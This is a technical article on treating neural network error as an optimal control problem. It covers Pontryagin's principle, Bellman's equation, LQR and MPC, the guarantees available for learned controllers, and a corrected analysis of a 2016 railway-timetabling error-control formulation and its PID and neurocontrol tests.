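# Controlling Neural Network Error as an Optimal Control Problem, and What It Guarantees for Learned Controllers

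## Network error, optimal control and what counts as a guarantee

Optimal control is the mathematics of finding the best way to steer a system that changes over time. Lev Pontryagin and his students formulated one of its two central results in 1956, and it was first applied to rockets. Richard Bellman worked out the other in the same decade. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network's outputs match a collection of examples.

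Some researchers treat reducing a neural network's error as an optimal control problem and look for the most efficient way to do it. Others use a network to control a physical system (the plant) in place of a slower controller, and then have to work out how much harm the network's mistakes can do. "Error" and "guarantee" mean different things in these two lines of work.

### Four quantities called error

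Training error is the average loss on the training examples. In *An Optimal Control Approach to Deep Learning*, Li and Hao (2018) write it as (1/S) Σ Φₛ(xₛ,ₜ₌T), where S is the number of examples, xₛ,ₜ₌T is the output of the last layer on example s, and Φₛ measures how far that output is from the target. Anyone who has the data and the weights can compute it exactly.

Generalisation error replaces the average with an expectation, E[Φ], over a fresh example from the same source. Computing it would require the full distribution, which nobody has, so practitioners estimate it from examples held back from training. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, accordingly places training under optimisation and generalisation under probability and statistics. A network that has memorised its examples can have zero training error and still do badly on new ones.

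The deviation of internal activity occurs only while a network runs. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. If layer t normally produces h̄ₜ for some input, but noise or a tampered input makes it produce hₜ instead, the deviation is hₜ − h̄ₜ. Reducing the deviation to zero restores the network's usual answer, which may still be wrong.

In a learned controller, the command error in state x is e(x) = κₙₙ(x) − κ(x), where κₙₙ(x) is the network's command and κ(x) is the command of the trusted reference controller it imitates. The plant therefore receives κ(x) + e(x), so the error acts like a disturbance at the plant's input, which is how *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) treats it.

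*Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) defines the same difference for a whole planned sequence of commands and calls its maximum ē. This maximum exists because the allowed states and commands form closed and bounded sets and the network is a continuous function, so both outputs are bounded. The argument doesn't give a value for ē or rule out one as large as the actuator's full range.

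A network's average error can be much smaller than its maximum error. If a network matches its reference exactly in 99 of 100 test states and is off by one unit in the other, its average command error is 0.01 and its maximum is 1. A plant that passes through that one state receives a command that is off by the full unit.

### States, controls and costs

Liberzon (2011) builds an optimal control problem from two ingredients. One is a control system, dx/dt = f(x, u) with x(0) = x₀, in which the state x collects the quantities that evolve and the control u collects the quantities one may choose, within an allowed set U. The other is a cost that attaches a number to every choice of u:

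J(u) = ∫₀ᵀ g(x, u) dt + h(x(T)).

The function g is the running cost, which accumulates over time, and h is the terminal cost, which is added once at the end. In Liberzon's example, a driver wants to park a car at the origin in the least time. The state is the car's position and velocity, the control is its acceleration, which must lie between −1 and 1, the running cost is the constant 1, and the final state must be (0, 0).

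In *An Introduction to Optimal Control and Recent Solution Strategies*, Grüne (2025) adds constraints that the state must satisfy at all times. Grüne also shows that the split between running and terminal costs is mostly a matter of notation, since adding a state c with dc/dt = g turns the whole running cost into the terminal value c(T).

The state in this set-up need not be physical. Li and Hao treat a network's layers as time, its activations as the state and its weights as the control, while a 2016 formulation uses the network's error level as the state. With a learned controller, the state is that of the plant being controlled.

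### Pontryagin's principle and Bellman's equation

Pontryagin's principle gives conditions that a best control has to meet. It introduces a costate p(t), with one component for each state variable, which measures how much the remaining cost would change if the state at time t were slightly different. Running cost and costate combine into the Hamiltonian, H(x, u, p) = g(x, u) + p·f(x, u). In the form that the lecture chapter *Continuous-time Optimal Control* uses, an optimal control and its trajectory satisfy three conditions:

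- dx/dt = f(x, u), with x(0) = x₀;
- dp/dt = −∂H/∂x, with p(T) = ∂h/∂x at the final state;
- at every moment, u(t) minimises H(x(t), u, p(t)) over all allowed u.

The state runs forward from a known start and the costate runs backward from a condition at the end, which makes the equations awkward to solve numerically. Some authors, including Li and Hao, flip the sign of the costate and maximise H instead, which is equivalent. The conditions are necessary for an optimum but not generally sufficient. They become sufficient when f is linear in x and u, the set U is convex and both costs are convex. Li and Hao note that if the Hamiltonian does not vary with the control, every control meets the conditions.

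Bellman's approach starts from the value function V(t, x), the least cost still to pay from state x at time t. Over a short step δ, the best one can do is to pay for the step and then continue optimally:

V(t, x) = minᵤ [ g(x, u) δ + V(t + δ, x + f(x, u) δ) ].

Expanding V to first order, cancelling V(t, x) and dividing by δ leaves the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation,

0 = minᵤ [ g(x, u) + ∂V/∂t + (∂V/∂x)·f(x, u) ], with V(T, x) = h(x).

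A smooth V that solves this equation for every t and x is the true optimal cost, and the minimising u is an optimal control. For any control, the bracket is zero or positive, so integrating it along the resulting trajectory shows that the control's cost is at least V(0, x₀). The minimising control makes the bracket zero, so its cost is exactly V(0, x₀).

The drawback is that the equation for V has to hold at every state, and a grid with 100 points per state variable needs 10¹² points for six variables. Pontryagin's conditions require the gradient of V only along one trajectory.

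Pontryagin's conditions, solved from one initial state, give a control as a function of time. Grüne calls this an open-loop control, which is fixed at the start and applied whatever happens later. Bellman's equation directly gives a closed-loop control, or feedback law, which is a map F(t, x) that computes the command from the observed state.

### One problem solved twice

One example is a system with a single state x that moves as dx/dt = u, with cost ∫₀ᵀ u² dt + x(T)². The first term penalizes control effort, and the second penalizes ending far from zero.

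By Pontryagin's principle, H = u² + pu. The state does not appear in H, so dp/dt = 0 and p is constant, equal to its final value 2x(T). Minimising H gives 2u + p = 0, hence u = −x(T), a constant too. Then x(T) = x₀ + uT = x₀ − T·x(T), so x(T) = x₀/(1 + T) and

u = −x₀/(1 + T).

The dynamics are linear and the costs convex, so this is the optimum. It costs x₀²/(1 + T).

For Bellman's equation, try V(t, x) = s(t)x² with s(T) = 1. The bracket becomes u² + (ds/dt)x² + 2sxu, and its minimum lies at u = −sx. Substituting that back leaves ds/dt = s², whose solution is s(t) = 1/(1 + T − t). The control is therefore

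u = −x/(1 + T − t).

As long as there is no disturbance, x(t) = x₀(1 + T − t)/(1 + T), so this expression always equals −x₀/(1 + T) and the answers agree.

Let T = 4 and x₀ = 10. Both controls start at −2, which would bring the state to 2 at time T if nothing disturbed it. At t = 2, a disturbance moves the state from 6 to 9. The open-loop control stays at −2, so the state ends at 5 and the remaining cost is 2·4 + 25 = 33. The feedback law switches to −9/3 = −3, so the state ends at 3 and the remaining cost is 2·9 + 9 = 27.

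Feedback also reduces the effect of command errors in the example. Suppose a network replaces the feedback law and its command has an error e of at most ε at every moment. Solving dx/dt = −x/(1 + T − t) + e shows that the error moves the final state by at most ε·ln(1 + T), about 1.6ε for T = 4. The same error added to the open-loop command can move the final state by up to εT, or 4ε.

### The linear-quadratic regulator and model predictive control

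The worked problem is the smallest case of the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which controls the system dx/dt = Ax + Bu to minimise the total of a running cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu and a terminal cost x(T)ᵀPx(T). Substituting V = xᵀS(t)x into Bellman's equation gives the feedback law u = −R⁻¹BᵀS(t)x, where the matrix S solves the Riccati equation, an ordinary differential equation, backward in time from S(T) = P. Setting A = Q = 0 and B = R = P = 1 recovers the formulas above. Engineers extend the method to nonlinear plants by linearising around a planned trajectory and applying LQR to deviations from it.

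LQR does not account for limits, such as those on actuators. Johansson (2018), in *Linear quadratic and model predictive control*, tests it on a model of a Cessna aircraft that has to descend ten metres. The controller works well until the simulation includes the elevator's ±15° limit, and then the aircraft oscillates widely.

In model predictive control (MPC), the controller measures the state at each time step, solves an optimal control problem over a short horizon with all constraints included, and applies only the first command of the plan. In Johansson's landing example, a quadcopter descends from 40 metres while a constant push that is not in the model acts on it. Following the plan computed at the start fails badly, but replanning at every step brings the craft close to the ground position, even though each plan uses the same wrong model.

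MPC can be unstable even when each of its plans is optimal. For one linear plant with two states, Johansson finds that MPC diverges with a horizon of one step, is stable with three, unstable with four to seven, and stable again beyond that. The model is exact in every case. The instability arises because the cost leaves out everything past the horizon, and a suitable terminal cost fixes it. MPC can also reach a state from which its planning problem has no solution, leaving it without a command to give. MPC is the usual reference controller for a faster network to imitate, because it must solve an optimisation problem at every step.

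### Kinds of guarantee

Results about networks and control make six sorts of claim, each with its own range and its own premises.

| Guarantee | What it asserts | Range | Premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality of a stated cost | No allowed control costs less | All allowed controls, from one start or from every state | The model is exact and the cost is the right one |
| Bound on error | The error never exceeds ε | Every state in a given bounded set | The plant stays in that set |
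| Local stability | The state stays near an equilibrium, or returns to it | All starts within some distance δ, perhaps a tiny one | The model is right near the equilibrium |
| Convergence to an invariant set | The state approaches a set that it cannot leave once inside | All starts in a larger stated set | Disturbances and command errors keep within their bounds |
| Constraint satisfaction | State and command respect their limits at every moment | All starts in a suitable set, all future times | The model and the disturbance bounds hold |
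| Probability over sampled starts | A new run succeeds with at least a given probability | Random starts from one distribution | Starts in use follow that distribution, and the simulator matches the plant |

An equilibrium is stable if for every distance ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any trajectory starting within δ of it stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if nearby trajectories also converge to it, and its region of attraction is the set of starting points from which they converge. That region can be small, as in Johansson's example xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ − sat(1.5xₜ), where "sat" limits the command to between −1 and 1. Near zero the state halves at every step, but any trajectory that starts outside [−1, 1] diverges.

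Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018), in *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*, linearise the plant and its neural network controller together at the equilibrium. The resulting matrix is the sum of a term for the plant's own dynamics and a term that contains the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. The equilibrium is locally stable if all the matrix's eigenvalues have negative real parts. Local stability therefore depends on the network's gradient at the equilibrium, and a bound on command error does not limit that gradient.

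The standard tool for proving stability beyond the immediate neighbourhood of an equilibrium is a Lyapunov function, a positive function of the state that decreases along every trajectory. Take dx/dt = −x + e, where the command error e has magnitude at most ε, and let V = x². Then dV/dt = −2x² + 2xe, which is negative whenever |x| > ε. The state therefore approaches the interval from −ε to ε and cannot leave it after entering. Convergence to zero is not guaranteed, because the error may never vanish.

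A system that meets its constraints now may still violate them later. With xₜ₊₁ = 2.5xₜ + uₜ and both |x| and |u| limited to 1, a start at 0.8 is within the limits, but even the strongest correction, u = −1 at each step, takes x to 1.0 and then 1.5. Johansson shows that a controller can respect the limits indefinitely only from starts with |x| ≤ 2/3. Proving constraint satisfaction requires finding such a set of starts first.

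Probabilistic guarantees come from testing a fixed network on simulated runs from N independently drawn starting states. If every run succeeds, then with confidence 1 − β, the probability of failure from a new start drawn from the same distribution is at most ln(1/β)/N. A thousand successful runs bound the failure probability at about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The bound applies only to runs of the simulated length, and the network may still fail from a cluster of states that the distribution rarely produces.

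Methods in this field differ in which of the four errors they control and in whether their results cover the network inside a feedback loop, where each command changes the next state the network receives. A method can succeed in controlling an error without its result covering the loop. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) notes that keeping command error small, though it is the error closest to the plant, does not in general ensure either that the constraints hold or that the closed loop is stable.

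## The error level as the controlled quantity: the 2016 formulation and its tests

The most literal way to control a network's error is to make the error itself the state of the control problem. Ignatenkov and Olshansky (2016), from a group of Russian railway engineers, did this for a network that produces train timetables. In *Extent of Error Control in Neural Networks*, they wrote an equation for how the error changes during training, added a control term and looked for the optimal control to lower the error. Their derivation contains mistakes, and the problem as they state it has no solution. The group later tested other controllers on the same kind of network, with mixed results.

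### A network that produces train timetables

The network represents a railway line over one day. Each layer is a station, and each of the 1,440 neurons in a layer is a minute of the day. A train is a signal that passes from layer to layer. If the signal leaves neuron 600 of one layer and arrives at neuron 615 of the next, the train departs from the first station at 10:00 and reaches the second at 10:15. The paths of all the signals form a timetable.

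In Ignatenkov's (2016) *Model of an Artificial Neural Network for Constructing a Train Schedule on a Double-Track Section*, every neuron connects to every neuron in the adjacent layer, with one set of weights for each direction of travel. Ignatenkov rules out links that would have a train arrive before it left, or sooner than the minimum running time allows, by setting their weights to zero. The other weights start as random numbers between 0 and 0.1, and they determine which train gets a given minute at the next station. Between two neighbouring stations there are 1,440², or about 2.07 million, links in each direction, including those ruled out.

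The training error is a sum of differences between the desired times and the times the network produces. It covers a single timetabling task because this network does not learn from a set of separate examples. Ignatenkov and Olshansky introduced the original training method in *Creating of an Artificial Neural Network for Train Schedule’s Elaborating*. In this method, links compete to carry a signal and the learning rate varies. The algorithm strengthens links that reduce the error and weakens those that increase it.

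The error often jumps during training. Olshansky (2023), in *Study of Training Quality of Multilayer Artificial Neural Networks*, attributes the jumps to how a signal's link is selected. The signal follows the link with the largest weight unless that link leads to a minute blocked by a train in the opposite direction. In that case it follows the link with the next largest weight, which can lead to a minute far from the desired one. A very small change in the weights can therefore cause a large change in the error.

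### The error equation and its cost

Let E(t) be the error level at time t during training. Ignatenkov and Olshansky model it as

dE/dt = s(t) + u, where s(t) = Σ (aᵢ cos wᵢt + bᵢ sin wᵢt).

The sum s(t) has seven harmonics and describes how the error changes when nobody intervenes. The control u is an extra rate of change. Control starts when the error crosses a preset level Δ and stops at a time t₁, which is free, once the error is below Δ. The cost to minimise is

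I = ∫ u² dt + E(t₁),

where the integral runs from the start of control to t₁.

The harmonics come from a spectral analysis of a recorded error signal. The frequencies run from 0.07 to 3.25, and the amplitudes from 0.22 to 0.55 of the largest error range. The starting error is 0.8777 on the same scale. The 2016 paper does not state how many training epochs (passes of the training algorithm) make up one unit of time.

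The model has problems even before optimisation. The harmonics come from the error, but the equation uses them for the error's rate of change. A harmonic with amplitude A and frequency w in dE/dt moves E up and down by A/w. For the slowest harmonic, this is 0.2236/0.07, or about 3.2, so that term alone would move the error by more than three times its largest range in each direction. Because the harmonics average to zero over time, the modelled error also oscillates around a fixed level without control, whereas the actual training algorithm reduces it.

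### The published derivations

Ignatenkov and Olshansky first apply Pontryagin's principle, in the version that maximises the Hamiltonian. With Ψ as the costate, they write

H = Ψ(s + u) − u² − E(t₁).

Setting the derivative ∂H/∂u = Ψ − 2u to zero gives u = Ψ/2. The second derivative is −2, so this is a maximum. The derivation so far is correct, except for the last term of H.

The costate equation is dΨ/dt = −∂H/∂E. The authors give its right-hand side as −1, which leads to Ψ = C − t and

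u = (C − t)/2.

The −1 comes from the term E(t₁), which does not belong in the Hamiltonian because a terminal cost affects the solution only through the costate's final value. The −1 also has the wrong sign, since a term −E in H would make −∂H/∂E equal to +1.

To find the constant C, the authors use a transversality condition, which states what must hold at a free end point:

δE(t₁) − H(t₁) δt₁ + Ψ(t₁) δE = 0.

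Here δE and δt₁ are small changes in the final error and the end time. The 2016 paper notes that δE is arbitrary, but then sets it to zero and keeps only H(t₁) = 0. If δE is arbitrary, its total coefficient must vanish, which gives the needed condition, 1 + Ψ(t₁) = 0. When substituting u = Ψ/2 into H(t₁) = 0, the paper also mistakenly prints Ψ³/4 instead of Ψ²/4 and reverses the sign of E(t₁).

Integrating the model with their control gives

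E(t) = Ct/2 − t²/4 + oscillating terms + C₁.

The error falls to minus infinity as t grows. The 2016 paper recognises that this contradicts the meaning of an error, and proposes stopping the control once the error drops below its intended final level. It then tries to derive a feedback law from Bellman's equation.

For this they use a function Φ(t, E) with the final condition Φ(t₁, E) = E. They maximise

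∂Φ/∂t + (∂Φ/∂E)(s + u) − u²

over u, which gives u = ½ ∂Φ/∂E, and then set the result to zero:

∂Φ/∂t + (∂Φ/∂E) s + ¼ (∂Φ/∂E)² = 0.

This mixes two sign conventions. In the maximising form, Φ is the negative of the remaining cost, so its final value should be −E. With a final value of +E, the exact solution gives u = +½, which raises the error.

The authors look for a solution of the form Φ = K(t)E. Substituting it gives

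(dK/dt) E + K s + ¼K² = 0.

This has to hold for every value of E at each moment, so the first term requires dK/dt = 0, and the final condition gives K = 1. The equation then reduces to s(t) = −¼ at all times, which is impossible for a sum of oscillations, so no function of the form K(t)E solves the equation.

The published equation has E(t₁)/E(t) in place of K and omits the square in the last term. This factor then appears in every term and cancels, leaving dE/dt = −s − ¼. This agrees with the original model, dE/dt = s + u, only if u = −2s − ¼, a control that oscillates with the harmonics. The paper solves its equation numerically and concludes that the control must vary quasi-periodically. The oscillation may well come from the algebraic step above.

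### A corrected solution

The following independent check does not appear in the group's papers. It keeps their model and cost and applies the standard conditions.

Without the terminal cost, the Hamiltonian is H = Ψ(s + u) − u². The error E does not appear in it, so dΨ/dt = 0 and the costate is constant. Its final value is −1, so it equals −1 throughout, and

u = −½,

whatever the harmonics. In the minimising convention the costate is +1 and the control is the same.

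Completing the square confirms the result without Pontryagin's principle. Let control start at time 0 with error E₀ and end at T, and let S(T) be the integral of s from 0 to T. The final error is E₀ + S(T) + ∫ u dt, so the total cost is

I = E₀ + S(T) − T/4 + ∫ (u + ½)² dt.

Only the last term depends on u, and it is smallest when u = −½ at every moment, so this constant control is optimal for any fixed T. For T = 4, the best control of the published form (C − t)/2 has C = 1. It raises the error during the first quarter of the interval and then lowers it, for a net reduction of 2. The constant control achieves the same reduction with an effort ∫ u² dt of 1 instead of 2.33.

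The end time in the 2016 problem is free, however. With u = −½, the objective to be minimized is E₀ + S(T) − T/4. On average, each extra unit of time adds ¼ in effort and lowers the final error by ½, so the objective falls by ¼. S(T) stays within fixed bounds because the harmonics average out, while −T/4 falls without limit, so no optimum exists.

Bellman's equation gives the same answer with a different trial solution, V = E + g(t), where V is the remaining cost. For a fixed end time T,

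0 = minᵤ [u² + dg/dt + s + u].

The minimum is again at u = −½, which leaves dg/dt = ¼ − s with g(T) = 0. The resulting feedback law does not depend on E, so measuring the error brings no benefit. Even if a disturbance suddenly doubles the error, the best control is still −½. This is because the terminal cost is linear in E, so each unit of error adds the same amount to it at every level. A terminal cost of E(t₁)² would make the best control depend on the current error.

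The 2016 formulation's rule of stopping at a preset level does not fix the problem by itself. Leave out the harmonics and suppose that control has to lower the error from 0.8777 to 0.1, a level chosen here for illustration, so the distance is D = 0.7777. Moving at constant speed v takes D/v units of time and v² × D/v = vD units of effort. A lower speed always takes less effort, so there is no optimum here either.

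Adding a penalty of c per unit of time removes the difficulty. The total becomes D(v + c/v), which is smallest at v = √c. If c = ¼, then v = ½, or u = −½, and the error reaches 0.1 after about 1.56 units of time. Raising c to 1 would halve that time. The original problem therefore has a solution only once someone chooses how heavily to penalize training time.

With harmonics in this repaired problem, the best control is still constant, but its strength depends on the value of s when the error reaches the target. The seven fitted amplitudes add up to 2.65, so at some moments the harmonics could be about five times as strong as a control of −½.

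### From a control curve to the weights

The equation dE/dt = s + u assumes that someone can change the error's rate of change directly. Even if the correct u were known, it would be only one number at each moment, which doesn't determine how to change the network's millions of weights. Finding weight changes that lower the error is the whole task of a training algorithm, and the model assumes that this task is already solved.

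Ignatenkov and Olshansky concede that implementing their control by changing links, gradients or the learning speed is "a very difficult problem". They call for experiments on how groups of weights affect the spectrum of the error. Farotimi, Dembo and Kailath avoided this problem in 1989 by using the weights themselves as the control.

In the next paper, *One approach to control of a neural network with variable signal conductivity*, Olshansky and Ignatenkov (2017) write that they are "not sure" the harmonic description holds in general. They instead split a recorded error curve into a trend, a periodic part and an irregular remainder, and propose the trend as the target curve for training. The trend may be a weak guide. When Olshansky later applied the same decomposition to a network with an improved training method, the trend contributed only about one fifteenth at the start of training,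 and the large jumps were in the periodic part and the remainder.

The 2017 paper also lists possible ways to influence the weights. One could strengthen bundles of links in chosen areas of the network, weaken links that lead to arrivals that are too early or too late, or do both. One could also mutate weights within a limited area or swap the weights of selected links. The paper gives no rule for how large any of these changes should be for a given value of u.

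Their main proposal is to let a second neural network learn the missing rule. After epoch k, the actual error Eₖ, the target error Eₖᵗ and the preceding weight changes U(k−1) are all on record. The second network learns the inverse relation

U(k−1) = f(Eₖ, Eₖᵗ).

In operation, it would receive the current error and the target for the next epoch, and output the weight changes to make. Olshansky and Ignatenkov did not test it. The relation they want to learn is also poorly defined. Many different weight changes lead to the same error, and the same change can have different effects depending on the current weights, which f does not take as input.

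They describe the role of the timetabling network as innovative. In the usual arrangement a neural network controls a technical or chemical system, but in theirs the network is the object under control.

### PID control of the error signal

A PID controller avoids the need for an error equation. It measures the gap r between a target and the actual value and outputs

K₁r + K₂ ∫ r dt + K₃ dr/dt.

The proportional term responds to the present gap, the integral term to the gap accumulated so far, and the derivative term to how fast the gap is changing. Engineers usually tune the three gains K₁, K₂ and K₃ by trial and error.

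Rozenberg, Dovgerd and colleagues (2020), in *Some approaches to improving the quality of artificial neural network training*, applied such a controller to the error of a timetabling network with 27 layers. The target was a smoothly falling curve, which Olshansky gives as A·exp(−kt), where A is the initial error. They made about 1,200 runs with K₁ between 0.1 and 1, K₂ between 10 and 40 and K₃ between 0.1 and 4.1. In each run, they added disturbances of 5 to 60 points per time step to the error.

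Only 10% of the trajectories were stable. The network tolerated disturbances of at most 10–15% of its average error in the stable mode. Rozenberg and colleagues conclude that the result "cannot be evaluated as practical". In his later account, Olshansky counts 136 stable runs out of 1,100, or 12%. The step sizes he lists give 12 disturbance levels for each of 100 gain combinations, or 1,200 cases, so each case probably had a single run, although the initial weights are random.

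Olshansky also measured how strongly the error reacts to a disturbance under PID control. For trains in one direction, a disturbance of 0.31% of the average error raised the error by 1.83%, about six times as much. A disturbance of 5.24% raised it by 22.88%. With higher gains, a disturbance of 5.53% still raised it by 20.81%, roughly four times as much, although feedback control should make disturbances smaller.

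The jumps in the error are a likely explanation. A PID controller uses present and past values of the gap, which give little warning that a signal's minute is about to be blocked. By the time the controller reacts, the signal may already be back on its earlier path.

### Control by a second neural network

Rozenberg and colleagues then replaced the PID controller with a small neural network, a three-layer perceptron, in a method they call direct neurocontrol. The network learns from recorded triples of the previous error, the current error and the control signal between them. In operation, it receives the two latest errors and outputs a control signal to the algorithm that routes signals through the timetabling network.

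The test used the railway line from Arkhara to Volochaevka, which has 27 stations, with 185 trains in 24 hours. The results below are in error points. An earlier version of the paper, *Some Approaches of Improving the Quality of Artificial Neural Networks Training* (Rozenberg, Olshansky and colleagues, 2019), defines the overshoot rate as the number of overshoots per 100 epochs.

| Training error | Traditional algorithm, no added control | PID controller, best gains (0.1 / 40 / 2.1) | Direct neurocontrol |
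|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 75 | 362 | 193 |
| Maximum | 134,795 | 211,585 | 57,895 |
| Median | 5,469 | 471 | 210 |
| Average | 16,548 | 1,830 | 384 |
| Standard deviation | 6,687 | 4,485 | 1,180 |
| Overshoots per 100 epochs | 50 | 15 | 0.4 |

Neurocontrol made training much steadier. It cut the median error by 96% and almost eliminated the overshoots. But the traditional algorithm reached the lowest error, 75 points. For timetabling, this minimum may matter more than the median, because a planner needs only one good timetable and can save the best one from training. With neurocontrol, training settles on a plateau, where about half of the recorded errors lie between 193 and 210, more than twice the traditional algorithm's minimum.

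The PID column shows the best of about 100 gain settings, yet it has the highest maximum and the highest minimum in the table. Two of the three chosen gains, K₁ = 0.1 and K₂ = 40, lie at the edge of the range tested, so better settings may exist outside it.

In the column for the traditional algorithm, the average and median differ by 11,079, but the standard deviation is 6,687. The average and median of a set of numbers can never differ by more than one standard deviation, so at least one of the three values is wrong, or they come from different sets of runs. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, though the drop in overshoots from 50 to 0.4 does not depend on these values. Rozenberg and colleagues do not report how many runs each column summarizes or compare the timetables with those of a conventional scheduling method.

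A simpler technique that Olshansky describes, "post-training", performs about as well as neurocontrol. The program stores the lowest error so far and retrains the network up to 25 times whenever a new epoch does worse. Without any optimal control, this method reached a minimum error of 0, with a median of 265, an average of 1,240, a maximum of 54,392 and three overshoots per 100 epochs. The comparison with neurocontrol is only approximate, because Olshansky describes post-training on a load of 170 trains.

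Olshansky also tried scaling the neurocontroller's signal in proportion to the current error, and found no significant difference. Without this scaling, the median and minimum errors for passenger trains in one direction were both 152. At least half of the recorded errors must therefore have been exactly 152, which is consistent with a controller that holds training on a plateau.

It is unclear in these tests how the control signal changes the weights. Rozenberg and colleagues mention a "universal algorithm" that converts a control curve into a direction for the network's signals, but they do not specify it. Olshansky adds the control signal to the current error to get a new target error, then uses an existing routine, such as PID or post-training, to try to reach it. Some of the improvement could come from that routine rather than the neurocontroller. Olshansky writes that one control curve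 has to act through 10⁵ to 10⁶ weights, and that this would require laborious study of how each weight affects the error.

### Feedback through an existing training setting

Other researchers avoid the missing link by controlling a setting that the training algorithm already uses. Zhao, Cerf and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback Control for Online Training of Neural Networks*, adjust the learning rate λ, which scales every weight update. After each epoch k they measure the loss and compute a new rate. Their proportional law is

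λ(k) = 0.01 × loss(k)/loss(0),

so the steps become smaller as the loss falls. A second law, PD, subtracts 0.05 × (loss(k) − loss(k−1))/loss(0), which raises the rate after an epoch that reduced the loss. A third, E/PD, starts by doubling the rate every epoch until the loss increases, and then switches to PD.

They tested the laws on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, with the training images arriving in five batches of 10,000. E/PD reached 95% of its final accuracy after 61 epochs, compared with 130 for the simpler laws. Its final accuracy was 7% higher than with the simpler laws and 3% higher than with common learning-rate schedules. Each result is an average of three runs. The controller uses the loss on the test images, so those images influence training and no longer provide an independent test.

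The stability argument is informal. Zhao and colleagues reason that a gradient step lowers the loss unless the learning rate is too large, and that well-chosen gains keep the rate small enough. But if the loss jumps by more than a fifth of its new value in one epoch, the PD formula gives a negative rate. The controller then falls back on the proportional law, which sets a higher rate when the loss is higher, even though the rate should be lowered if an excessive rate caused the jump.

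A follow-up, *Event-Based Control for Online Training of Neural Networks* (2020), has the controller update the learning rate only after the loss has risen, because the PD law can reduce the rate even while a larger one is still working well.

In *Ctrl-A*, Christensen, Bench and colleagues (2026) instead control the ratio of training loss to validation loss (the loss on held-back images). A low ratio suggests that the network is memorising its training images. They control this ratio by adjusting the strength of data augmentation, which alters the training images, for example by rotating them or changing their brightness, to make them harder to memorise.

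After each phase of training they update a number ξ by

ξ(new) = ξ + K × (measured ratio − target ratio),

where K is a positive gain. For each type of alteration, they then find the strength at which accuracy on altered validation images falls to a fraction ξ of the normal accuracy. This becomes the upper limit for the next phase. At ξ = 0.9, for instance, rotations can be strong enough to cut accuracy to 90% of normal. If the ratio is too low, ξ falls and the alterations become stronger, which raises the training loss.

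Christensen and colleagues report competitive accuracy on four image benchmarks. Unlike the 2016 formulation, theirs specifies what action the controller takes, and there is a known reason why that action changes the controlled quantity. The controller's power is limited because each alteration has a maximum strength. The method also uses the validation images throughout training, so a fair estimate of generalisation error requires a separate test set.

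Another class of optimisers, also called PID, applies the integral and derivative terms to the gradient of each weight and has no target curve for the error. The integral term accumulates past gradients, and the derivative term responds to the change between successive gradients to reduce overshooting. Saini, Ahuja and colleagues (2026), in *An Improved Adaptive PID Optimizer with Enhanced Convergence and Stability*, report training losses several orders of magnitude below those of competing optimisers on two benchmark and two medical datasets. They present the best runs from several settings.

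In *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues find that work on controlling training has so far used only relatively simple techniques, and they expect more advanced ones to bring greater benefits. Their survey also covers PID controllers placed inside a network, which correct its activations rather than its training.

In all of this work, "stable" describes a training run. In the 2020 tests, it means the error stayed near its target from epoch to epoch despite disturbances. None of these training loops contains an equation for a plant, so their stability would not carry over to a plant that the finished network later controlled.

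## Training as optimal control: learning schedules and layer weights

Ignatenkov and Olshansky fitted their error equation to a recording, and their control had no known link to the weights. Deriving the equation from the network and its training algorithm avoids both problems. Some researchers do this and use the training schedule, such as the learning rate or the order of tasks, as the control. Others treat the network's layers as time and its weights as the controls.

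### The best learning rate for a single weight

Suppose a network has one weight w and has to learn an unknown number w*. Each training example is a measurement y of w* with random noise of variance s². After each measurement, the training algorithm moves the weight a fraction h of the way towards y:

w(new) = w + h(y − w).

The fraction h is the learning rate. Let E be the expected value of (w − w*)² before the update. The update keeps a fraction 1 − h of the old deviation and adds h times the new noise. Because the noise is independent of the old deviation, the expected squares add up:

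E′ = (1 − h)²E + h²s².

This is a small optimal control problem with E as the state and h as the control. A large h removes more of the old error but lets in more noise. Setting the derivative −2(1 − h)E + 2hs² to zero gives the best compromise,

h = E/(E + s²).

Substituting it back gives E′ = Es²/(E + s²), which is easier to read upside down:

1/E′ = 1/E + 1/s².

Each example therefore adds the same amount, 1/s², to the inverse of the error. Starting from E = 1 with s² = 1, the first three steps are:

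| Step | Error before | Best h | Error after | Error after with h fixed at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 11/32 |

The error never falls below 1/3 with the fixed rate, because each update adds as much noise as it removes, but it reaches 1/101 after 100 steps with the best rates.

Minimising the error at each step also minimises the final error. For any h, a larger E leads to a larger E′, so accepting a higher error now never lowers the final error. The Bellman value function, which gives the lowest error that can be reached in n more steps, is V = 1/(1/E + n/s²).

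The rates 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 make w the plain average of its starting value and the three measurements. They can be computed before training, but only if E and s² are known. If the true starting error is 4 instead of 1, the same rates leave an error of 7/16, or 0.44. The best rates for a starting error of 4 would leave 4/13, or 0.31.

### Many weights and a fixed training time

Bordelon and Mori (2026), in *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*, solve the same problem for a random feature model, in which the input passes through many fixed functions, called features, and training adjusts one weight per feature. They derive an equation for the expected squared error of each weight. For one feature of unit variance and a large batch, this equation reduces to the one above, with s² equal to the noise variance divided by the batch size.

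With many weights, the best schedule keeps the learning rate high for a long time and leaves noise reduction until late in training, so it no longer minimises the error after each update. Weights on features that vary little learn slowly and need the high rate, even when a lower one would reduce the noise immediately. Noise that enters early does little harm because later updates remove most of it.

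When the best learning rate falls depends on two exponents, a and b. The k-th feature has a variance that falls as k⁻ᵇ and a contribution to the target that falls as k⁻ᵃ. If a is larger than b, which Bordelon and Mori call the easy phase, the best rate falls gradually, in proportion to (1 − t/T)²ᵇ⁻¹, where t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. For b = 2, the rate halfway through training is one eighth of its starting value. If b is larger than a, the hard phase, the best rate stays at the highest stable value for most of training and then drops. The drop takes up a smaller share of training as T grows.

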